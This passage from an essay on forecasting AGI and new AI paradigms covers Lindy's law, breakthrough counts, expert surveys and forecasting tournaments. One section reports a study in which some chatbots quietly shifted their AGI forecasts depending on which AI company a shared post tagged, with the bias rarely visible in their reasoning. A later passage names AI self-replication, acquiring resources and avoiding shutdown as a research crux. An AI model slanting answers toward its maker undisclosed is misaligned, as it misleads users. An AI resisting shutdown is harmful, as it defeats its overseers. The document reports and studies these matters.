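The order of the questions may explain part of the gap better than the reason Sarma and colleagues give, which is that automating labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. Their reason doesn't fit the survey, which told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Before estimating the date for all occupations, respondents considered several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last that machines could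 do. Picturing the hardest job probably makes full automation seem further off.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the gap persisted in the next round of the survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. With 1,580 respondents, the date was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, 56 years later. The researchers say it isn't clear why the gap is so large. They also think the survey underrepresents people at leading AI companies, who publish less in the venues from which it drew its names.

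Wording can change a forecast even when the definition of AGI stays the same. A survey can ask for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, or for the chance that it arrives by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can shift the date by 10 to 15 years. They also find that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI, since people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

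The most extreme result comes from a survey published in 2023 by the Forecasting Research Institute. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", with examples of rare events such as a lightning strike for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second.

The respondents were college graduates from the general public, not the experts and superforecasters in the institute's tournament, so this result doesn't show that AI researchers' estimates would change nearly as much. The two versions differed in both the answer format and the examples, so we can't tell which had more effect. One of the institute's researchers has since argued that the result reflects the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities more than the effect of phrasing in general.

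That seems right, and it limits what we can learn from the result about AI paradigms. Someone who gives 60% to transformers is unlikely to switch to one in a million because the questioner asks for odds. But a person who thinks language models will almost certainly never be AGI might write "5%" when asked for a percentage and "1 in 10,000" when asked for odds, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to prepare for that possibility.

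### Asking a language model

People now ask chatbots questions like these, and irrelevant details can affect the answers. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's answers favour the company that made it. In one test, the user shared a post by Gary Marcus criticising the idea that LLMs will lead to AGI, and asked for the probability that they will. The researchers varied which AI company the post tagged at the end. The question was about AGI from any company, so the tag shouldn't have affected the answer.

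Six models each gave 1,000 answers for every combination of three wordings and the company tagged in the post. The average probability from Claude Opus 4.7, made by Anthropic, was about 3.2 percentage points higher when the post tagged Anthropic than when it tagged another company. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no overall preference for OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro, made by Google, gave a probability about 3.9 points lower when the post tagged Google.

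The size of the shift depended on the wording. Claude Opus 4.7's shift was 1.4 points with a formal version and 6.0 with a casual one. Gemini's ranged from a slight rise with the formal version to a fall of 9.7 points with the casual one. A possible bias rarely came up in the models' reasoning, which was mostly available only as summaries, so a user who read it would have had little warning.

Betley and colleagues attribute such shifts to the models' own values, but acknowledge that they infer this from behaviour. This explanation fits Claude's results better than Gemini's, since a preference for its maker would have raised Gemini's answers. Most of the shifts are also small compared with the gaps between markets.

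The three versions of the question also differ slightly in meaning, although the researchers describe them as rewordings. The plain version is about whether AGI will be achieved via large language models by 2035. The formal one is about whether it will be reached "primarily through scaling and refining" them before 2035, and the casual one is about the next decade. A careful forecaster could give each a different probability. This doesn't undermine the comparison between companies, which the researchers made separately within each wording, but anyone who pools the answers into one probability of "AGI via LLMs" is averaging forecasts of different claims.

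### One claim rewritten as three

Take the familiar claim "Large language models won't get us to AGI." To make it precise, two people who disagree could first settle on definitions. They might say that an AI passes if independent examiners find that it does at least as well as the median professional in 45 of 50 named office jobs. It is based on a language model if the component that makes the plans and final decisions began as a network trained to predict text. Reinforcement learning, tools, added memory and recurrent layers are all allowed. The original sentence could then mean any of these:

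- **First AGI:** if any AI passes by the end of 2040, the first to do so won't be based on a language model. If none passes, the forecast is void.
- **Deadline:** no AI based on a language model will pass by the end of 2040.
- **Sufficiency:** at the end of 2040, at least seven of ten researchers, chosen in advance by both sides, will say that more computing power and further training could never have been enough for a language model to pass.

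Suppose a sceptic gives 40% to the first-AGI claim and a 50% chance to some AI passing by 2040. That commits her to a 30% chance (0.50 × 0.60) that the first AI to pass does so by 2040 and is based on a language model. The deadline claim is false in all of those cases, so she can give it at most 70%. If she had given it 85%, she would have to change at least one of her numbers.

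## How forecasters derive a probability for a new paradigm

After settling the wording, the forecaster can base her probability on how long the current paradigm has lasted, how often new ones have appeared, or what current systems can't do.

### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In its most common mathematical form, if an approach has led for a years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

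a / (a + t).

This is 50% when t equals a, so the median wait equals the time already passed. It is 75% when t equals a/3, so there is a 25% chance of a change within a third of that time.

Scott Alexander applied the law to AI on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. The transformer was nine years old, so he put the median wait for an equally revolutionary paradigm at nine years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within three. Deep learning, which he dates to 2010, gave a median of sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. He concluded that even people who think AGI needs another advance of that size should give it a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years.

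Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains the intuition with a geyser. If a sign says that the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, it probably won't erupt in the next hour, because you would have to have arrived at the very end of a very long wait. If the sign says it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour seems likely. Alexander recommends the law as a default for people who treat AI progress as a complete mystery.

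The formula comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and predicted that it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later, and he published his method in 1993. He reasoned that if you look at something at no special moment, you are equally likely to be at any point in its life. If its age is a and its total lifespan is T, then a/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The thing lasts at least t more years if a/T is no more than a/(a + t), which has probability a/(a + t).

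Gott tested the method on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reports that 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within his 95% intervals. The intervals also held for about 94% of 313 world leaders. But they are extremely wide, predicting a remaining lifetime between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times it. For the transformer, that is between about twelve weeks and 351 years. Success with such wide intervals is weak support for a claim about the next three years.

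### When the formula applies

In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves argues that Gott's derivation fails once you know the thing's age. In a large sample of dogs, about half are in the first half of their lives, but a twelve-year-old dog doesn't have an even chance of reaching 24. In 1999 Caves picked six dogs over ten years old and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each that it wouldn't live to twice its age, with two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott refused, partly because he thought the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from Caves's full list. By 2008 all six dogs had died.

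Caves objects only to applying the formula to everything. The formula gives the right answer if, before learning the age, you thought the probability density of a lifespan T was proportional to 1/T². On that assumption, a lifespan of 10 to 20 years is ten times as likely as one of 100 to 200 years, and no particular length stands out. The assumption suits someone who knows of no relevant time scale. We know one for dogs, and Caves thinks we usually know one for human institutions and creations too.

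Some commenters on Astral Codex Ten made the same complaint about AI. One pointed out that a forecaster in 2007 would have had to predict a 40-year wait, because the last breakthrough on Alexander's list was the multi-layer perceptron in 1967. Deep learning arrived in 2010. In 2011, the same method would have predicted another advance of that size in one year.

Large swings in the forecast aren't necessarily a mistake, though. Another commenter compared the forecaster to a video game player who is waiting for a rare item and doesn't know how rare it is. Each failure suggests that the item is rarer than she thought, so her estimate of the remaining wait should rise. Ord shows that if the yearly rate of change is constant but unknown, and all rates up to some high limit are equally likely at first, then after *a* years without a change, the chance of lasting *t* more is very close to *a*/(*a*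 + *t*). Lindy's law can therefore hold even if transformers don't become harder to replace as they age, because the forecaster learns from their survival that the rate is probably low.

Ord also separates calibration from accuracy. If you predicted that everyone would live as long again, and did so in every year of their lives, you would be too high half the time and too low the other half, but badly wrong about most infants and most 80-year-olds. A forecaster who knows only the transformer's age can't do much better than Lindy's law, but one who knows more should use that knowledge.

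She also has to decide which advance to count from. After the transformer, Alexander's list has chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. If she counts reasoning models as the latest paradigm, a is 2, which gives a 25% chance of another advance like them within eight months.

### Counting past breakthroughs

Caves uses a baseball example to show what other information can add. In 1996 Gott applied his rule to the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917, and got a 10% chance that they would win by 2005. Giving each of about 30 teams an equal chance every year would have made it 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. One title doesn't prove much, but the number of teams is clearly relevant, and Gott's rule doesn't use it.

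New paradigms are repeated events too, so a forecaster can estimate how often they arrive. One of Alexander's commenters suggested a Poisson process, a model in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. If n breakthroughs occurred in T years, the estimated rate is r = n/T, and the chance of at least one more in the next t years is

1 − e^(−rt).

Alexander's list has four breakthroughs in the sixteen years from 2010 to 2026, a rate of one every four years. The chance of another within three years is 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 53%. If only deep learning and the transformer count, the rate halves and the chance falls to about 31%. Other reasonable lists give other answers:

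| Breakthroughs counted | Number and period | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's list from 2010, plus ResNet (2015) | 5 in 16 years | 61% |
| Alexander's list from 2010 | 4 in 16 years | 53% |
| Deep learning and the transformer | 2 in 16 years | 31% |
| Alexander's list from 1967, plus backpropagation (1986) | 6 in 59 years | 26% |
| The transformer only | 1 in 16 years | 17% |

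The additions come from his commenters. One proposed ResNet, a design that made very deep networks easier to train, as a better landmark than anything in 2010. Others were surprised that he left out backpropagation. The last row drops deep learning because its arrival sets the starting date, and counting the event used to choose that date inflates the rate.

All five rows are compatible with the same history of AI. They differ in how big an advance has to be to qualify, and the same problem arose when people tried to count insights as large as deep learning. A forecaster who says "53%" without giving her list therefore leaves out the most important part of her forecast.

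The rate of breakthroughs is also uncertain because there have been so few. If two is the right count, the standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about one breakthrough in 66 years to one in 2.2 years. The chance of another within three years could then be between 4% and 74%.

The list probably also misses recent breakthroughs, because people recognise them late. One commenter left an AI doctoral programme in 2016 after deciding that deep learning was a fad. If the transformer's successor came out in 2025 as an obscure paper, it wouldn't be on anyone's list yet. Such omissions bias the estimated rate downwards by an unknown amount.

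The rate may also change over time. It would slow if easy discoveries ran out. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers, which in practice keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained them unusually fast. Because AI systems are also starting to help, he expects the next paradigm sooner than Lindy's law predicts.

### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is a fuller version of this approach, although it forecasts AGI rather than a new paradigm. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, around the time AI research began. Every year this person learns how much research and computing power has gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability they should give in 2021 to AGI by the end of 2036.

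Davidson begins with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assume that all chances from 0 to 1 are equally likely at first. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

1 / (n + 2).

After 64 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/66 that it will arrive in the next year and about 20% that it will arrive in the next sixteen. But someone using the rule in 1956, with no failures yet to count, would have put the chance of AGI within a year at 50%.

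Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose the first-year chance. If it is 1/X, then in the version he favours, the chance of success within t years after n failures is

t / (X + n − 1 + t).

Laplace's rule is the case where X = 2. Davidson considers values of X from 100 to 1,000 reasonable, based on comparable cases such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. His central value of 300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

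He then redefines a trial as a given percentage increase in the total research done on AI, or in the computing power used to develop the largest systems, instead of a calendar year. Because he expected both to grow quickly, these versions have more trials before 2036, and the central figure rises to 8% with research and 15% with computing power. He combines the versions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and gets about 8%. Other inputs he finds plausible give between 1% and 18%, and he acknowledges that he set the weights by intuition.

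The same formula works for the transformer. Suppose that in 2017 a forecaster would have given a one in ten chance that an equally important advance would follow within a year. After nine years without one, the probability she assigns to one in the next three years is 3/(10 + 8 + 3), or 14%. If her initial estimate had been one in thirty, it would be 7%. Lindy's law gives 25%. The result of Davidson's method depends heavily on the initial estimate, which Lindy's law doesn't use.

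A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's model, called the method useless because there is no clear first trial and no sensible probability to give it. This is a serious problem for forecasting AGI, since research in 1956 could hardly have produced it. It is less serious for forecasting the transformer's successor, because the trials have a definite starting date and the forecaster can look up how long at least a few earlier architectures were dominant.

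Another commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued that the present isn't a random moment in the wait for AGI, because far more people are interested in AI timing near the end of the wait than at the beginning. If their number grows exponentially, the median person asking the question lives one doubling time before AGI arrives. This is Gott's argument with people in place of years, so Caves's objection applies to it too. We know how many people have asked so far, but how many will ask later depends on when AGI arrives, which is what we want to predict.

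### From missing abilities to a probability

A forecaster who knows how language models work can list the abilities they lack and ask whether current methods could supply them. Hassabis's list, described earlier, is typical: continual learning, long-term memory and learning from a few examples, which researchers call sample efficiency.

A deployed language model normally has fixed weights. It can use anything in its context window, the text available to it at that moment, but what it works out there doesn't change the weights. One commenter on Alexander's essay estimated that models are also 10,000 to a million times less sample-efficient than people. Poor sample efficiency would limit the usefulness of a model that could keep learning. Another commenter considered an AI that could learn on the job but needed a hundred times as many examples as a person. Someone would have to show it a task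 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten, which no employer would bother to do.

The commenters disagreed about whether such gaps require a new paradigm. Some thought continual learning needs a different architecture. Others thought the obstacle was mostly commercial, because laboratories replace their models every few months, so a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again after each upgrade, and many customers want a model that behaves consistently. One commenter cited a new paper that had improved sample efficiency about a hundredfold in small language models. If that held for large ones, it would close a good part of the gap without a new paradigm, but results with small models often don't carry over.

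Even a specific failure can be hard to diagnose. A commenter who had watched Claude Opus 4.7 play Pokémon said that it correctly explained why it couldn't use an item, predicted that another attempt would fail, and then tried again several times. One reader blamed the lack of continual learning. The commenter disagreed and called it a failure of reasoning, because everything the model needed was still in its context window. A lack of continual learning suggests that a new architecture is needed, while more training might be enough to fix a failure of reasoning.

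To turn her list into a probability, the forecaster estimates the chance that current methods will supply each ability. Suppose she gives 80% to memory, 60% to sample efficiency and 70% to continual learning. If these are independent, the chance that current methods supply all three is

0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = about 34%,

so she gives 66% to needing something new. But a model that learned from a few examples would probably be much easier to teach on the job. If she raises continual learning to 95% in the cases where sample efficiency is solved, the product becomes 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.95, or about 46%, and the probability of needing something new falls to 54%.

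The list may also omit an obstacle nobody has noticed, which is the catch-all problem again, or include abilities that AGI doesn't need under the chosen definition. Davidson tried a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own prior. This lowered the chance of AGI in the early decades of research but hardly changed the result for 2036, because Davidson didn't assume how many of the achievements were complete by 2020. A list of missing abilities provides that information, but it relies on the forecaster's judgement about each one.

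Alexander uses a different argument, based on mechanism, to limit how new the paradigm has to be. Human brains are neural networks and have general intelligence, so he expects AGI to use neural networks and probably deep learning. Commenters objected that artificial networks only loosely resemble brains, which are analogue, learn continuously and send signals in loops. A reply, apparently from Alexander, compared the two kinds of network to coal and nuclear plants, which are both power plants. This comparison supports his claim about neural networks in general but gives little support to deep learning as engineers practise it now, because the features the commenters listed might be the ones that matter. One commenter thought AGI might need a change as large as digital computing, for which Lindy's law would suggest a wait of about 80 years.

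### Inventing, adopting and needing a new paradigm

These methods estimate different things, and it is easy to use a number from one as though it came from another. "A new paradigm" can refer to three claims:

- **Invention:** somebody publishes an approach that later turns out to be as important as the transformer.
- **Takeover:** the new approach replaces the old one in the leading systems.
- **Necessity:** AGI can't be reached without it.

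Alexander counts his nine years from the invention of the transformer, so his 25% is the probability of another such invention within three years, and a takeover would come later. If the forecaster gives an approach invented in those three years a 40% chance of also taking over within them, her probability of both is 0.25 × 0.40, or 10%. Her total probability of a takeover should be higher, because an approach that already exists could also take over.

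The claim that AGI needs a new paradigm means that the current one is not sufficient, and it doesn't involve a date. Of these forecasting methods, only listing the missing abilities addresses that claim. Counting past breakthroughs doesn't, because a new approach may take over just by being cheaper. A 53% chance of another breakthrough within three years is therefore compatible with any probability that AGI needs one.

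### Whether a new paradigm would delay AGI

Alexander uses the three claims to support his main conclusion, that needing a new paradigm may not delay AGI by much. First, the paradigm could arrive in three to five years, which is about how long people who expect AGI from LLMs alone think AGI will take. Second, laboratories could exploit it quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power now exists.

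His figures support a weaker conclusion. The formula that gives a 25% chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years. For an advance the size of deep learning, it gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 48 years. The 25% chance of an advance within three years counts against dismissing AGI as certainly remote because it needs a new paradigm. But someone who accepts Lindy's law and thinks a new paradigm is necessary should still consider a long delay more likely than a short one.

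The probability also depends on how long a new paradigm takes to develop after its invention. If development takes L years, the paradigm has to be invented within 10 − L years to be ready in ten. With the transformer's nine years in the formula, the chance of this is 50% if L is one year and 36% if L is five. Faster development raises the probability, but most of the uncertainty remains because it is about when the invention comes.

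Alexander also makes an argument that doesn't depend on Lindy's law. He says that in the past, new paradigms let scaling continue after an old one stopped turning extra resources into better results. LLMs still benefit from scale, so the leading laboratories have little reason to risk replacing them. If progress stalls, he expects the laboratories to spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, then continue from where LLMs stopped. Extrapolating from current progress could then predict AGI correctly even if LLMs never reach it.

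One commenter accepted most of this but thought the process would be more gradual. New base models would stop improving first, but laboratories could keep improving the old ones with further training, which would give them a year or more to find an alternative. Another commenter expected an economic crash, with investment in AI falling by orders of magnitude until something new came along. The reply was that scaling seemed to stall briefly around 2024 and the economy waited, although a stall of several years would be bad. If investment collapsed, the computing power that makes the quick recovery Alexander describes plausible would stop growing just when laboratories needed it.

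A third commenter pointed out that smaller laboratories already can't afford to keep scaling, so they have good reason to test unusual ideas now. This supports Alexander's view that proposals will be available when the large laboratories want them. It also means that a search is already under way and hasn't yet produced a clear successor, though smaller laboratories couldn't easily show that an idea works at the largest scale.

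Alexander's companion essay offers the airspeed record as a less encouraging precedent. The record rose through three or four generations of technology, each replacing the last as it reached its limits. Then ramjets topped out at about 3,500 km/h, nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, and the record still stands. AI laboratories have much stronger incentives, but the example shows that a series of successful replacements can end.

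There is also a tension between Alexander's two arguments. Lindy's law treats the next paradigm as arriving at a rate that has nothing to do with how LLMs are doing. In his second argument, laboratories look for it seriously only once LLMs stall. If he is right about that, a forecaster should split her estimate:

P(new paradigm) = P(stall) × P(new paradigm given stall) + P(no stall) × P(new paradigm given no stall).

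Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that LLMs stall in the next three years. She thinks laboratories have a 70% chance of finding a new paradigm in that time if LLMs stall, and a 10% chance if they don't. Her total probability of a new paradigm is (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.1), or 22%. This is close to the 25% from Lindy's law, but if LLMs stalled next year, she would raise her probability towards 70%, while someone relying on Lindy's law alone would lower theirs slightly because another year had passed without a new paradigm.

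## Whether numbers improve disagreement between experts

Splitting a forecast into parts, as with the chance that LLMs stall, also gives other people something specific to dispute. A colleague might accept the 20% chance of a stall but think 70% is far too high for finding a new paradigm afterwards. Numbers could help experts who disagree by showing them where they differ, correcting false beliefs about what others in the field think, or bringing their views closer together. Two experts can understand exactly where they differ without moving any closer to agreement.

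### Splitting a disagreement into parts

Take two forecasters, A and B, who disagree about whether AGI will arrive by 2035. Their numbers are invented:

| Claim | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are sufficient for AGI | 70% | 20% |
| AGI arrives by 2035, if they are sufficient | 90% | 90% |
| AGI arrives by 2035, if they aren't | 50% | 10% |

A's total probability of AGI by 2035 is

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 78%,

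and B's is

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 26%.

They are 52 points apart. They agree about what happens if language models are sufficient, so they can stop arguing about that. To see how much the first row matters, give B A's 70% and leave her other numbers alone. Her total becomes

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 66%,

a rise of 40 points. On this count, sufficiency accounts for 40 of the 52 points, and the last row accounts for the other 12.

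The split depends on which number B changes first, though. If she first adopts A's 50% in the last row, her total rises 32 points, from 26% to 58%, leaving only 20 points for sufficiency. Neither order is more correct. Averaging the two gives 30 points for sufficiency and 22 for the last row.

The order matters because B's forecast depends more than A's on whether language models are sufficient. B thinks AGI by 2035 is 80 percentage points more likely if they are, while A thinks it is only 40 points more likely. If A persuaded B about language models, B's forecast would rise by 40 points. If B persuaded A, A's forecast would fall by only 20, because A thinks researchers have an even chance of finding another route in time. If A and B knew only that they disagreed about language models, they could fail to notice that they also disagree about how soon a successor would arrive.

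Comparing numerical forecasts clarifies a disagreement only if the questions cover what the two people disagree about. Someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AGI is can expect AGI to take a long time without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. If the two compared only their forecasts of benchmark scores, they could miss most of their disagreement, so they would also need to say how likely AGI is to follow soon after a given score.

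### The argument under *Foom & Doom*

A June 2025 dispute about AI paradigms shows how much a few numbers can help. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that a new kind of AI, with learning algorithms like the brain's, will go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within two years, and perhaps much faster. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all domains. He guesses that the last stretch will take at most about 30 person-years of research. Most AI safety researchers consider this sort of scenario very unlikely. Byrnes's explanation is that, unlike him, they expect LLMs to scale to superintelligence.

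If that were the whole explanation, nearly all of the disagreement would be in the first row of a table like A and B's, and anyone who came to share his doubts about LLMs would also expect a sudden jump.

One critic, commenting on Byrnes's writing about superintelligence, put about 65% on LLMs being the key paradigm behind AGI, or behind the full automation of AI research, if AGI arrives before 2035. The critic's very tentative figure for superintelligence was 30%. So the critic and Byrnes both thought that LLMs probably wouldn't scale to superintelligence, yet they still disagreed about the jump. The critic also wrote that the argument didn't depend much on views about LLMs.

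The critic gave about 3% to an extreme version of the scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) gets from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. Suppose all of that 3% falls in the 70% of cases where superintelligence doesn't come from scaling LLMs. Even then, the critic's probability in those cases is only

0.03 / 0.70 = about 4%.

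This is rough because the critic attached different conditions to the two figures, but it suggests that giving up on LLMs entirely would hardly have changed the critic's view of the extreme scenario.

Readers can't tell from the critic's estimate for two weeks how far apart the critic and Byrnes are, because Byrnes allows up to two years and might also think two weeks unlikely. The critic gave a higher probability, about 20%, to a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress at some point before extremely capable superintelligence. Byrnes calls his scenario his central expectation but doesn't put a probability on it. If both had put probabilities on the same event, readers could have measured the gap.

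The larger disagreement seems to be about what happens after somebody finds a new paradigm. A reader commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that weak versions would come first, probably on large clusters of chips and perhaps combined with LLMs. Byrnes had compared brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch and needed little extra work to go from skilled to far beyond any human. But the reader estimated that the same step in Go would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. The reader also thought brain-like AI was less likely than not, even if the successor to LLMs is very different from them, but added that this "doesn't explain all of the disagreement".

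So the two could make more progress by discussing a question like "How many person-years of research will separate the first useful system of the new kind from superintelligence?" than by debating LLMs again. Byrnes has already estimated 0 to 30 person-years.

In a shorter exchange about the essay, two commenters came close to agreeing after one of them gave a probability. The first saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years if LLMs fell short, and worried that everyone seemed to expect AGI in a decade or so regardless. The second replied that researchers can now afford many experiments on the scale of a human brain, estimating that a training run with as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. The first found this plausible but not compelling. The second then put the chance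 of AGI within a decade at around 20% if progress fizzles, and the first answered, "I'm not sure we disagree then."

Until then, the two had seemed to disagree about whether AGI would come soon. But a handful of comments can't show how often a number reveals agreement, and these two might soon have found without numbers that they agreed.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

Byrnes estimates that probably more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Such impressions can be wrong about individuals, as the critic's 30% shows, and about whole fields. A survey can check them by asking people what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe.

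*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) did this for natural language processing (NLP). In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey. The paper analyses the answers of the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Respondents rated each statement on a four-point scale from "agree" to "disagree", with no neutral option, although they could decline to take a side. They then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, in steps of 20 percentage points.

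One statement was a strong claim about language technology rather than AGI. It was that scaling up established techniques with the computing power and data that could exist this century would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Only 17% of respondents agreed, but on average they had predicted that 47% would, the largest gap in the survey.

Respondents made the opposite mistake about the alternatives to scaling, underestimating support for each of three views by 12 to 19 points. Half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% thought the same of strong assumptions that experts build into a system. Another view, held by 61%, was that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would draw clearly on linguistics or cognitive science.

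An average guess of 47% doesn't necessarily show that researchers believed the field was evenly split, because people who have no idea may choose the middle option, and the guesses varied widely. But guessing near the middle can't explain the underestimates. Exactly half of researchers agreed about linguistic structure, so guesses near 50% would have been about right, yet the average guess was at least 12 points too low. Researchers evidently believed that their field was more enthusiastic about scaling than it was.

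Respondents estimated the split of opinion on some other questions accurately. On average, they guessed that 49% would agree that a model trained only on text could in some sense understand language, and 51% did. They were also roughly right about two statements on AGI, each of which just under 60% agreed with. So the errors were about particular views, and more confident respondents were not more accurate. Those who were completely confident in their guesses were off by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident.

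The sample is a weakness because only about 5% of the 6,323 qualifying researchers responded. Of the respondents, 58% were from the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association, and many had found the survey through Twitter. But for the predicted 47% to be right for all qualifying researchers, about 49% of nonrespondents would have to agree with the scaling claim, nearly three times the share of respondents who agreed. That is possible but would mean a very strong response bias.

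The survey also took place before ChatGPT, so it isn't a reliable guide to what NLP researchers think now. Like the AAAI, Michael and colleagues counted opinions without asking for credences. Their result supports measuring what a field believes, but agree-or-disagree questions can do that without probabilities. They also didn't test whether learning the true figures changed what anyone believed or how they argued.

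### A tournament for persuasion

Experts might not come closer to agreement even when they give numbers and know one another's numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to bring participants closer to agreement in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose estimates Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how the tournament worked. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats.

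The superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams. The organisers next put them into mixed teams, and finally each team read a summary of another team's arguments. The process lasted from June to October, and the organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

After four months of argument, neither group had moved much, and the median AI expert still thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Differences in short-term expectations didn't explain the gap well, since people who were worried about AI made fairly similar forecasts for the next few years to those who weren't.

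In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. In July 2025 an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%.

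Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now trust the experts more on AI's mathematical progress. The result was about 3.7 times (8.6 / 2.3) as likely on the experts' forecast as on the other group's, so judging by that question alone would raise her confidence in the experts from 50% to about 79%. But accuracy about mathematics is weak evidence about extinction. Across the tournament, the institute found no relation between people's short-term accuracy and the long-term risk they expected, so the results gave neither side a reason to concede.

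### Searching for cruxes

Perhaps the participants hadn't engaged with one another deeply enough, since they had many other topics to cover. The institute then ran a smaller project on AI alone, which it called an adversarial collaboration. It brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). For eight weeks in 2023, the two groups read, debated and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's mind.

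The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%. The researchers concluded that neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

They asked participants for questions that would resolve by 2030 and estimated how much each would narrow the gap. A worked example with A and B shows the idea. Suppose A and B, who give 70% and 20% to language models being sufficient for AGI, choose the question "Will a language model run a small online shop for a year without human help by the end of 2028?" A gives this 60% and B gives it 30%. They also say what they would think afterwards:

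| | A's credence in sufficiency | B's credence in sufficiency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| If a model does it | 80% | 48% | 32 points |
| If none does | 55% | 8% | 47 points |

Each person's two later credences have to average out to the present one, weighted by that person's own forecast. For A, 0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 55% is 70%, as it should be. If we use 45%, the average of their two forecasts, as the chance that a model succeeds, the expected gap is

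0.45 × 32 + 0.55 × 47 = about 40 points.

The question would therefore close about 10 of the 50 points, or a fifth.

The participants in the real project found no crux nearly that good. One of their best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected this question to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

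The researchers concluded that the two groups mostly understood each other and disagreed little about the years to 2030. The groups disagreed more about the long run and about general outlook, such as how quickly the world tends to change and who carries the burden of proof. They were more than a hundredfold apart on a narrower claim with a shorter horizon, but they were close on whether AI would do severe harm within a thousand years, including extinction, large falls in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

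Using numbers was a success here, even though the groups didn't converge. In words alone, the sceptics would have sounded as if they dismissed the dangers of AI altogether. Both sets of numbers together make it clear that they thought serious harm quite possible, but not in the form or at the speed the other group feared.

A dispute about paradigms may have better cruxes than one about extinction. New models appear every few months, so people who disagree about whether LLMs can learn on the job or handle long projects will see relevant evidence well before 2030. But people who disagree about what a future paradigm would do, such as Byrnes and his critics, have no such evidence to wait for, which puts them in much the same position as the 22 participants.

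### Disagreement and doubt

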